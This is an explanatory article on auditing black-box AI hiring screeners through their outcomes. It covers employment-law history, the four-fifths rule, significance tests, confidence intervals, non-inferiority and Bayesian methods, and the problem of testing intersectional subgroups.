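# Auditing opaque AI systems by their outcomes

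## What outcome audits measure and how employment law shaped them

An outcome audit assesses a decision system by its decisions or their consequences, without examining the system's code, model weights or training data. Most of the statistics auditors use come from US employment discrimination law. Agencies and courts have compared the selection rates of different groups since the 1970s, at first mainly for written tests. Vendors, regulators and researchers now apply the same calculations to software.

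An employer might buy a résumé screener that recommends some applicants for interview and rejects the rest. If the vendor will not disclose the model, the employer has only black-box access, meaning it can see the tool's inputs and outputs but not how the tool reaches its decisions. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination laws, warns that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. How much can the employer learn from the decisions alone?

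### What an auditor can work from

The obvious starting point is the employer's own records, which show who applied, whom the tool passed and, if the employer collected the information, each applicant's sex, race or age. These records show what happened to real people, in the proportions in which they applied, but they are much weaker evidence of why it happened. If the tool passes fewer women than men, the records alone cannot show whether it responded to signs of sex in the résumé or to something else, such as years of experience, that it might have treated the same way in a man.

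An auditor can also send its own inputs. In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, often the name, and compares the responses. A consistent difference over enough pairs suggests that the signal caused it. Because the applicants are invented, the test does not measure how many real applicants lose out. A test that varies only the name would also miss a tool that treats both names identically but marks down career breaks, which could reduce women's chances of an interview more than men's.

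The remaining material for an audit is follow-up data, which record what happened to people after the decision, such as whether those hired performed well or stayed. An auditor can use these data to check whether the tool's choices were good and to run a hit-rate test, which compares how often the people selected from each group later turn out well. But an employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done.

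Employment law grew up mainly around records of real decisions, and its basic measures are simple ones.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system passes, recommends or hires. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) describes two imaginary firms with identical impact ratios.

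| | Men hired / applied | Women hired / applied | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 30 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 |
| Firm 2 | 3 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 |

Both measures need a yes or a no for each applicant, but many screening tools return a score, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. When the scores of two groups have different distributions, the impact ratio changes with the cutoff. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm could pick a cutoff that equalizes the selection rates while the underlying ranking still favors one group. If interviewers later see the ranking, the other group is again at a disadvantage, at a stage the audit did not cover.

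The ratio also depends on how selective a process is, so it can look better even when the gap in hiring rates is larger. In another of their examples, an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a gap of half a percentage point and a ratio of 0.75. A less selective employer hires 90% and 73%, which gives a higher ratio of 0.81, although the gap is 17 points and the employer rejects Black applicants at nearly three times the rate of white applicants (27% against 10%).

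### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

The practice of judging a hiring procedure by its results grew out of a dispute over written tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but it allowed professionally developed ability tests that employers did not design, intend or use to discriminate. According to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), some employers took this as permission to use any professional test, whatever its effect on minorities, as long as they did not mean to exclude anyone, but the government considered intent irrelevant.

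In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, holding that a practice with an adverse impact on minorities is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. The company had been selecting workers by intelligence test scores and high school diplomas, which *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler, Moeller and colleagues, 2014) describes as largely correlated with race. Congress confirmed the Court's interpretation the following year. Lawyers call this theory disparate impact. Adverse impact, the factual part of the theory, is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the cause.

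A plaintiff with a disparate impact claim can begin with counts of who applied and who was selected, without having to prove what the employer intended. People who audit opaque software borrowed from this body of law because they can begin with the same kind of counts, without knowing how the model works.

Judging counts requires a threshold, but the Supreme Court has resisted setting one by formula. The most familiar threshold, the 80% rule, came from California. *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (2009), a blog post on employment statistics, traces it to a panel of 32 professionals that the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The commission published the state's guidelines on selection procedures in October 1972.

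By the end of 1976, federal agencies had produced two competing sets of guidelines. In August 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice replaced these with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The legal standing of the Uniform Guidelines is now in doubt, because a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found their framework inconsistent with Title VII, as the law firm NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not treat a smaller gap as evidence.

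The EEOC and its partner agencies offered the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for keeping enforcement attention on serious discrepancies, not as a definition of discrimination. Some civil rights groups objected that it would let unlawful discrimination through. Some employers and professionals asked the agencies to make statistical significance the basic test instead. The agencies answered that most employers do not hire, promote or assign enough people in most jobs to warrant relying mainly on significance tests.

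They also wrote in exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. A recruiting drive, or a reputation that discourages some people from applying, can change the applicant pool and make the ratio misleading. Employers need not do the calculation for groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant labor force. This exception was meant to reduce paperwork, but it lets the smallest groups go unexamined.

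Courts have generally declined to turn the rule into law, and a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a technical assistance document on hiring algorithms, repeated that the rule is no substitute for a test of statistical significance. Even so, software developers have long used the 0.8 threshold. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object to this practice in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*.

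### The three steps of a disparate impact case

A Title VII disparate impact case has three steps, and selection rates are used in the first. The plaintiff must show, usually with statistics, that a particular employment practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. This showing, called the prima facie case, requires the employer to defend the practice but does not establish that the employer broke the law.

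The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers normally do this by validating the procedure, which means showing that performance on it is related to performance on the job. The Uniform Guidelines recognize three ways to validate a procedure. An employer can show a statistical relationship between scores and measures of job performance (criterion-related validity). It can show that the test samples an important part of the job, as a typing test does for a typist (content validity). Or it can show that the test measures a psychological trait that underlies success in the job, such as leadership ability (construct validity). For a résumé screener with an undisclosed model, criterion-related validity looks the most practical to test from outside, and testing it requires data on how the people hired later performed.

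If the defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's business needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed this way. This again requires a different kind of evidence, a comparison of the tool with another tool, a different cutoff or a different version of the same model.

Selection rates are therefore evidence about the disparity, but not about the defense or the alternative. If the employer's records contain only final hires, a low rate for women might come from the screening software or from the managers who interviewed the people it recommended. To attribute the gap to the software, an auditor needs the counts from the stage where the software was used.

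Under the Guidelines, a procedure without adverse impact generally needs no validation, so nobody has to show that it predicts anything. A tool that selected applicants by lottery would predict nothing, yet its impact ratio would be very close to 1 over a long enough run. When the agencies circulated a draft, psychologists complained that the rule encouraged the use of invalid procedures as long as they had no adverse impact. The agencies revised the wording but kept the principle.

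In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found that the emphasis on outcome disparities and the four-fifths rule significantly affects how vendors of hiring assessments work. Raghavan and Kim describe how developers usually test a model for differences in selection rates, remove the data attributes that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may be a sincere attempt to avoid discrimination, but it also makes a prima facie case harder to bring. An auditor who later runs the same test on similar data will mostly learn that the developer already adjusted the model to pass it.

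### Chance, and how much the data can settle

The two firms in the table have the same impact ratio, but they do not provide the same evidence. Firm 2 hired three men and two women from ten applicants of each sex. Five hires cannot split evenly, so this was as close to equality as the firm could come, yet it fails the four-fifths rule. If it had hired two men and three women, it would have failed in the other direction.

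To deal with this, statisticians ask what chance alone could produce. They start from a null hypothesis, an assumption they hold until the data count strongly enough against it. Raghavan and Kim describe the null hypothesis in these cases as the claim that a practice is not discriminatory. The calculation tests a narrower claim, that the two groups' true selection rates are equal. A true rate is the one that would emerge over a very long run of similar applicants. Chance affects the results even when the software always gives the same answer to the same résumé, because who applies in a given year is partly luck.

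A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. For Firm 1, a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10, which means that if men and women had equal true rates, samples of this size would show a gap of ten points or more in either direction about one time in ten. It does not mean there is a 10% probability that the firm treats men and women equally, which is a common misreading. Courts have used conventional cutoffs of 10%, 5% or 1%, and a result below the chosen cutoff is statistically significant. At the 5% level, Firm 1's gap is not significant, even though the firm fails the four-fifths rule. For Firm 2, the p-value is 1 because every possible division of its five hires is at least as uneven as the one that occurred.

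Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a screener passes 30% of 100,000 men and 29% of 100,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.97, yet the p-value is about one in a million. Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, but the p-value does not measure practical significance, which is whether the gap is large enough to matter.

A confidence interval is more informative here because it shows how large the gap could be. It gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data, and a method for producing 95% intervals captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For Firm 1's impact ratio, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.41 to 1.09. That range includes both equal pass rates and a tool that passes women at less than half the rate of men.

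The width of the interval reflects the test's low power. Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if that gap exists. Suppose the true rates at Firm 1 are 30% for men and 20% for women. With 100 applicants of each sex, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 37% of the time. In most years, an auditor would report no significant disparity even though one existed.

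An employer with few applicants or poor records is therefore more likely to pass a significance test than an employer with the same true gap and plenty of data. A result of "no significant disparity" means only that the auditor did not find a harmful gap, which does not show that there is none. To show that, the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a gap would be harmful and gather enough data to rule it out, as in a non-inferiority test. If the limit were an impact ratio of 0.8, the whole confidence interval would have to lie above 0.8. Firm 1's interval begins at 0.41, so its data would not rule out a harmful gap.

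## Calculation and simulation: how the standard tests behave in small samples

The four-fifths rule and a significance test can disagree about a tool, and which one the tool fails depends largely on how many people applied. Suppose a small employer has 20 male and 20 female applicants, and its résumé screener passes 12 of the men and 9 of the women. A large employer has 10,000 applicants of each sex, and its screener passes 50% of the men and 48% of the women.

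| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, men and women | 60% and 45% | 50% and 48% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| z | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| p-value from the z-test | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| p-value from Fisher's exact test | 0.53 | 0.005 |
| p-value from the mid-P version | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| 95% interval for the impact ratio | 0.41 to 1.37 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance, and its ratio would have been 0.83 if the screener had passed one more woman. The large employer passes the rule comfortably, even though chance would produce its gap only about once in 200 samples.

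The ratio and the significance test conflict in the same two ways on real records. *What Happened in Hazelwood* (Meier, Sacks and Zabell, 1984) collects counts from employment lawsuits. One company hired 86 of 2,499 white applicants and 24 of 1,050 Black applicants for utility crew jobs in 1977. The ratio of selection rates was 0.66, but the gap was not statistically significant. In a civil service examination, 99 of 113 white candidates and 40 of 55 Black candidates passed, which gave an acceptable ratio of 0.83 but a significant gap. The first case had too little data despite having more than 3,500 applicants, because only 110 were hired. When selection rates are low, precision depends mostly on the number of people selected.

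### The z-test

The two-sample z-test divides the observed gap by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. At the small employer, p is 21/40, the denominator is 0.158, and the gap of 0.15 gives a z of 0.95. If the true rates are equal, z falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, so 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level.

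In a consultancy paper, *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, Morgan (2010) reports that the z-test was the main measure in the vast majority of settlements reached by the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the Labor Department office that polices federal contractors.

The test relies on a normal approximation, which becomes poor when the counts are small. In 1925 the statistician R. A. Fisher published a rule of thumb that every cell of the table should have an expected count of at least five. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, considers even this rule suspect for tables of this size.

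The z-test also assumes that each decision is independent of the others, and having more applicants does not fix the test when this assumption fails. Meier and colleagues compare a group in which 40 of 100 people pass with one in which 60 of 100 pass, which gives a z of 2.83. If each group were made up of 25 clusters of four people who always passed or failed together, the correct z would be 1.41, and the gap would no longer be significant. A screener's decisions could be similarly dependent if the same people apply repeatedly with nearly identical résumés.

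### Fisher's exact test and the mid-P version

Fisher's exact test replaces the approximation with counting. It takes as given that the small employer had 20 men and 20 women and that 21 people passed, and it asks how often a random choice of 21 people from the 40 would include nine women or fewer. The probability of exactly k women is

C(20, k) × C(20, 21 − k) / C(40, 21)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Adding the probabilities for nine women, eight, seven and so on gives 0.264. Doubling this to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction, as Yates recommends, gives the 0.53 in the table.

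That is well above the z-test's 0.34, and statisticians have complained for decades that Fisher's test is conservative, meaning that it finds significance less often than its stated level implies. This happens because counts of people are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible. Yates illustrates the problem with ten tosses of a fair coin. The chance of eight or more heads is 5.5%, and the chance of nine or more is 1.1%. A test at the 5% level therefore requires at least nine heads, and it wrongly rejects a fair coin only about 1% of the time.

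Hiring data also change in discrete steps. Yates lists every possible outcome for two groups of five people with true rates of 50%. His list implies that a two-sided Fisher test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm only about 2% of the time. This low rate benefits the employer but hurts applicants, because a test that raises fewer false alarms is also less likely to detect real disparities.

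The mid-P version, which the statistician H. O. Lancaster proposed, counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. At the small employer, the probability of exactly nine women is 0.161. Subtracting half of that from 0.264 leaves 0.183, and doubling gives 0.37, close to the z-test's result. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test*, simulated conditions typical of adverse impact work and found that mid-P outperformed Fisher's test across a wide range of them. Mid-P also controlled false alarms better than the z-test in very small samples, although the z-test was sometimes slightly more powerful. Morgan nonetheless expected the contracts office to keep using the uncorrected Fisher test for small pools. The office used that test when a sample had fewer than 30 people and each subgroup had fewer than five.

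### Do fixed margins fit hiring?

Fisher's test treats both the row and column totals of a table, called its margins, as fixed. In a hiring table, these are the numbers of men and women who applied and the number of people who passed. Statisticians have long disagreed about this assumption, and an employer rarely knows all of these totals in advance.

The choice can greatly change the answer. Suppose three men and three women apply, and a screener passes all the men and none of the women. If each applicant had an independent 50% chance of passing, the probability of this result would be 1 in 64. If exactly three applicants had to pass and any three were equally likely, it would be 1 in 20. In 1945 the statistician George Barnard proposed a test that used the first kind of calculation and appeared more powerful than Fisher's. He had abandoned it by 1949, but other statisticians have since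 revived it.

Yates argues for fixing the margins however the data arose, because the total number who passed shows how informative the sample is, even though it is almost no evidence of whether a screener favored men. If everyone passed, for instance, there is no gap to find. Yates compares this to a card game in which two players deal five cards from each of two packs and bet on whether the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. Before anyone looks, the chance is about 5%. A player who learns that five of the ten cards are red should raise the estimate to about 10%, and one who learns that only two are red should refuse to bet.

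The opposing argument starts from how selection happens. Morgan describes an employer that knows how many people it will hire but not who will apply, so only one margin is fixed. When a test has a passing score, the number who will pass is also unknown, and some recent writers prefer a statistical test that fixes neither the number nor the makeup of those who pass. An AI screener that forwards the top 20 résumés fixes the total, while one that forwards every résumé scoring above 70 does not. Experts have not settled the matter, and Graham Upton, who opposed Fisher's test in 1982, endorsed it ten years later.

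The long dispute matters less to an auditor than it might seem, because all three tests lead to the same conclusion about both employers in the table and their results differ less as samples grow. Much of the conservatism of Fisher's test arises because counts are whole numbers, so the p-value changes in jumps. The mid-P version largely corrects for this without requiring anyone to decide which margins are fixed. An auditor should choose the test before seeing the data, because an employer with a borderline result could otherwise pick whichever test puts the p-value on the favorable side of 5%.

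### An interval for the impact ratio

The usual confidence interval for the impact ratio works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way above 1:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ]

Converting the two ends back from logarithms gives the interval. The products n₁p₁ and n₂p₂ are the numbers of people selected, which is why 110 hires from 3,500 applicants leave so much uncertainty. For that company's utility crew jobs, the formula gives an interval of about 0.42 to 1.04.

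The method assumes independent decisions and reasonably large counts. It fails if the screener passes nobody from one group, because zero has no logarithm. Analysts often avoid this problem by adding 0.5 to each count.

The small employer's interval runs from 0.41 to 1.37, so the data are consistent with a tool that passes women at less than half the men's rate and also with one that passes them at a rate more than a third higher. The large employer's interval lies between 0.9 and 1, so its screener very probably does pass women less often, but by a small margin. The four-fifths rule and the z-test seemed to conflict because the first measures the size of the gap and the second tests whether chance could explain it. The interval can be used to judge both.

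### False alarms under the four-fifths rule

An even-handed screener can often fail the four-fifths rule when few people apply. Suppose its true selection rate is 20% for both men and women, and 50 of each apply. The number selected in each group follows a binomial distribution. Summing the probabilities of every combination in which the women's rate is below four-fifths of the men's gives 28%. The men's rate is equally likely to fall below four-fifths of the women's, so the rule flags one sex or the other in more than half of such audits.

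False alarms become less common only slowly as the groups grow. With 200 applicants in each group, the women's ratio would still fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time, and with 500, about 4%. Comparing more than two groups increases false alarms, because the rule compares every group with the one that has the highest rate, which may be highest only by chance.

The rule also misses real disparities. If the true rates are 20% for men and 14% for women, the true ratio is 0.7. But with 50 applicants in each group, the observed ratio is 0.8 or higher about 39% of the time.

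The agencies addressed the problem of small numbers in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a companion to the Uniform Guidelines. *Questions & Answers* describes an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.75. If one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher, at 20% against 18.75%. Where changing a single decision would reverse the order, the agencies consider it generally inappropriate to take enforcement action or demand proof that the procedure is valid. They may take a different view if the lower rate persists over time.

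This check is easy to apply, but it gives little protection when the groups are similar in size. With equal groups, switching one decision can reverse the order only if the gap is exactly one person, and a one-person gap produces a ratio below 0.8 only if the leading group had four or fewer selections. The check does not help the small employer, because switching one decision still leaves men ahead, 11 to 10. For the even-handed screener with 50 applicants of each sex, it would remove fewer than one in a thousand of the false alarms.

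Meier and colleagues called the Guidelines as a whole "confusing to the point of incoherence." The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines from January 2027, although other agencies could continue to apply them.

### What the simulations found

Real selection usually has more than one stage, and simulations can model all of them. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, simulated a two-stage selection process. In their first study, the majority and minority groups had the same distribution of ability, so every violation of the four-fifths rule was a false alarm. They varied the share of minority applicants and used pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 people.

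Roth and colleagues found false alarms between 10% and 35% of the time with 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, and a first hurdle that passed 30% or 10% of applicants. The minority group had only 24 people, so one or two decisions could change its selection rate substantially. Many of the false alarms disappeared when the researchers followed each violation with a significance test, using Fisher's test for the two smaller pools and a chi-square test for the largest.

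In their second study, the groups had the average score differences that earlier research had found on real selection tests. An employer that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview would violate the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Adding a significance test again reduced the number of violations, but this time the groups' scores differed. The test that had removed false alarms in the first study could therefore hide real disparities in the second, and an auditor with one set of records does not know which study resembles the employer.

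Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared the false-alarm rates and power of several significance tests, focusing on small samples. They concluded that significance testing was of limited value in such samples because its power was so low. This low power is a bigger problem than the choice among the z, Fisher and mid-P tests.

For the small employer, the z-test detects only a large disparity. If 12 of 20 men are selected, the difference is significant at the 5% level only when five or fewer of the 20 women are selected, which gives an impact ratio of 0.42 or lower.

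### How many applicants are enough

An auditor can estimate the necessary sample before collecting any data. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of applicants needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. An auditor needs about 385 people in each group to detect a difference between true rates of 50% and 40%, and about 3,200 to detect one between 10% and 8%. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, but auditing the more selective tool requires more than eight times as many applicants.

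The agencies were reluctant to rely on significance tests partly because of this lack of power and partly because the tests were hard to use in practice. According to Meier and colleagues, California's original version of the four-fifths rule required both a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance, but compliance officers had trouble running the tests in the field, and the significance requirement gradually fell out of use.

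Meier and colleagues want to restore both parts of the test. They object to relying on significance alone because it can penalize trivial gaps, and not only at very large companies. If 320 Black applicants with a true pass rate of 65% and 320 white applicants with a true pass rate of 70% take a test, they calculate about a 23% chance that a significance test would indicate adverse impact, although the true impact ratio is 0.93.

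Requiring both conditions is a sensible way to decide whom to accuse but a poor way to certify that a tool is acceptable, because a small employer would almost always pass.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite presumption, here that the true impact ratio is 0.8 or lower. Drug researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. For a hiring tool, the auditor calculates a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, using the interval formula with 1.645 in place of 1.96, and the tool passes if that bound exceeds 0.8. If the true ratio is 0.8 or lower, the tool has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

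Under this test, the large employer passes with a lower bound of about 0.94, even though its gap was statistically significant. The small employer had no significant disparity, but it fails because its lower bound is 0.45. This is the only test considered so far in which a pass supports the claim that the disparity is acceptably small. It also gets harder to pass as the sample shrinks.

If the true selection rates are equal, a tool needs about 250 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of passing when the selection rate is 50%, and about 2,230 when it is 10%. An ordinary test needs more, 385 and 3,200 per group, to detect a ratio of 0.8 with the same power. Part of the difference comes from the one-sided 5% level, but at a stricter 2.5% level the first figure rises only to about 315. An auditor with enough data to find a four-fifths disparity generally has enough to rule one out when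 the true rates are equal.

Tools that are acceptable but imperfect need larger samples to pass reliably. If the true rates are 50% for men and 45% for women, the ratio is 0.9, and an 80% chance of passing requires about 990 applicants in each group. This ratio is closer to the limit, so the estimate has to be more precise.

Someone also has to choose the limit. There is no statistical reason to treat 0.8 as the boundary of acceptable harm, and the EEOC expressly denies that its rule of thumb means tolerating up to 20% discrimination. A stricter limit of 0.9 would be easy to defend on moral grounds, but for a tool with a true selection rate of 50% in both groups, it would raise the required sample from about 250 applicants per group to about 1,100.

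### Bayesian estimates for a small group

Auditors can use Bayesian methods to learn something useful about a group that is too small for any of these tests. The auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the observed decisions. For selection rates, a convenient kind of prior acts like a set of imaginary earlier applicants. A uniform prior, which treats every selection rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, has the same effect as adding one selected and one rejected applicant to each group.

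For the small employer, this gives estimates of 13 in 22 for men and 10 in 22 for women. The probability that the women's true rate is lower than the men's is 82%, and the probability that the true impact ratio is below 0.8 is about 56%. These probabilities describe the screener directly, and people often misread a p-value as this kind of probability. They also seem to summarize the evidence fairly, since it favors a disparity but leaves its size very uncertain.

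The method also works when no one in a group is selected. If a screener rejects all eight applicants from a group, the observed selection rate is 0% and the usual interval for the ratio cannot be calculated. With a uniform prior, the estimated rate is 10%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 28%.

In a small sample, the prior can decide the result. Suppose the vendor asks the auditor to account for the screener's earlier record by using a prior with the weight of 100 previous applicants of each sex, half of them selected. The probability that the small employer's true ratio is below 0.8 drops from about 56% to about 9%, although nothing about its 40 applicants has changed. If the earlier record came from the same tool and similar applicants, the lower figure is better because it uses more evidence. If it came from a different version of the model, the prior has merely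 outweighed the data. An auditor can guard against this by publishing the result under several priors, including one under which a disparity is likely.

Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses Wald tests, which are closely related to the z-test, for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also calculates the smallest disparity that an audit could detect for a group of a given size. This defines a "no-power zone" where the data are insufficient to reject the hypothesis that the system is fair.

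### Employers too small to pass

The most practical complaint about non-inferiority testing is that every small employer would fail, including those whose tools are perfectly fair. An employer that selected 10 of 20 men and 10 of 20 women would have a lower bound of 0.59 on the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, well short of the 0.8 needed to pass. If it selected 50% of each group, it would need 109 applicants per group to pass. With only 20 per group, it could barely pass by selecting 12 women and 9 men, so an employer worried about the test would have a reason to favor women.

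That is a strong argument against treating a failed non-inferiority test as proof of wrongdoing, but a weaker one against the test itself, because the auditor can reach three verdicts. If the whole interval lies above the limit, the audit has shown that the tool is acceptable. If the whole interval lies below the limit, there is good evidence of a harmful disparity. Otherwise, the auditor should report that the audit is inconclusive.

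Yates makes a similar recommendation for testing anti-tank shot. Inspectors fired 12 rounds from a new batch and 12 standard rounds at a steel plate, and rejected the batch if it did significantly worse. When nearly all the rounds went through the plate, or nearly none did, the comparison could not be significant, even for a defective batch. Yates wanted inspectors to record "No verdict" in those cases and test again. In a worked example with five rounds of each kind, the test rejected only about a third of the seriously defective batches that received a verdict.

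An employer cannot produce more applicants to enlarge its sample, but it can combine several years of records if the tool and the applicants have not changed too much. The vendor can usually gather more data by pooling results across customers. A hundred customers with 20 male and 20 female applicants each would supply 2,000 of each sex, which is more than enough for a tool that passes half of them and nearly enough for one that passes a tenth. Pooled results would describe the tool's average behavior across those customers and could conceal a disparity at one of them. Even so, a rule that placed the burden of proof on the vendor would place it on the party most able to collect the evidence.

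## Statistical theory: testing many intersectional groups at once

The tests so far compare one group with another, usually women with men. A screener can pass separate tests on sex and race while rejecting everyone from one combination of the two. Suppose 1,040 people apply and the screener selects 30% of them.

| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 168 of 600 (28%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
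| Women | 72 of 200 (36%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 72 of 240 (30%) |
| All | 240 of 800 (30%) | 72 of 240 (30%) | 312 of 1,040 (30%) |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for both sex and race, yet the screener selected none of the 40 Black women. If each of them had a 30% chance of being selected, the probability of this result would be less than one in a million. An auditor who looks only at the totals for sex and race has no reason to calculate this probability.

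Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a starker case in which a classifier accepts every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. They found similar violations when applying standard machine learning methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common techniques for making models fairer often equalize results on single attributes but leave substantial gaps for intersectional groups, those defined by two or more attributes together. A developer who adjusts a screener until its race and sex ratios pass could easily produce such a gap without noticing.

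### Combined claims in court

Judges have disagreed about whether the law recognizes this kind of harm. Before 1970, General Motors employed one Black woman at its St. Louis plant, as a janitor, although some white women worked in the seat and upholstery department. The company hired 154 Black women over the next four years. In January 1974 it laid off its most recent hires, including every Black woman in production.

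Five of these women sued. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc.* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri allowed them to allege race discrimination or sex discrimination "but not a combination of both." The court objected to new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination," as quoted by the Women's History Network. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept this reasoning in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). It upheld part of the judgment on other grounds and sent the rest back.

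The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had lost a promotion to a Black man, and the trial judge noted that women held 16 of the employer's 36 supervisory posts. The appeals court held that when a plaintiff alleges discrimination against Black women, the fair treatment of Black men and white women is irrelevant. It pointed out that Title VII uses "or" in its list of protected characteristics, and that the House had refused to insert "solely" before "sex."

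The Ninth Circuit's *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994) concerned a law professor of Vietnamese descent. According to *Lam's Legacy*, an article in the California Law Review, the trial court had ruled out bias against Asian women because the university had favorably considered an Asian man and a white woman. The appeals court reversed, holding that race and sex were inseparable in her claim.

Under *Jefferies* and *Lam*, an employer could not use the totals in the table above to rebut a Black woman's claim. But each plaintiff alleged discrimination against herself as an individual, and neither case required a method for testing dozens of small groups.

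### More groups, fewer people in each

The Missouri court's worry about combinations has some mathematical basis, since n yes-or-no attributes produce 2ⁿ groups. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with 2,592 groups, formed from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without counting age. An employer with 10,000 applicants would have fewer than four per group on average.

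Real groups also differ greatly in size. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only six are Hispanic women over 80. When the patients are grouped by sex, age and race or ethnicity, nearly half of the 32 groups have fewer than 25 patients.

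### The most-selected group as the yardstick

The impact ratio becomes unreliable well before groups get this small, because it compares each group with whichever has the highest rate. Take 14 groups of 100 applicants and a screener whose true selection rate is 30% for all of them. Chance moves each observed rate by a typical amount, its standard deviation:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.046

In 14 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest values lie on average about 1.70 standard deviations from the mean. The expected extremes are therefore

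highest rate: 0.30 + 1.70 × 0.046 = 0.378

lowest rate: 0.30 − 1.70 × 0.046 = 0.222

and their ratio is 0.222 / 0.378, or about 0.59. This even-handed screener would satisfy the four-fifths rule for every group only about once in 1,000 audits. If an auditor sorted the same 1,400 applicants into two equal groups, the typical ratio would be 0.94. With 14 groups, each would need about 550 applicants before the typical ratio reached 0.8, and the screener would still fail about half the time.

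Switching the benchmark to the overall rate of 30% helps only partly. The lowest rate divided by this is 0.74, which is still well below 1 because the auditor picked the lowest group after seeing the results.

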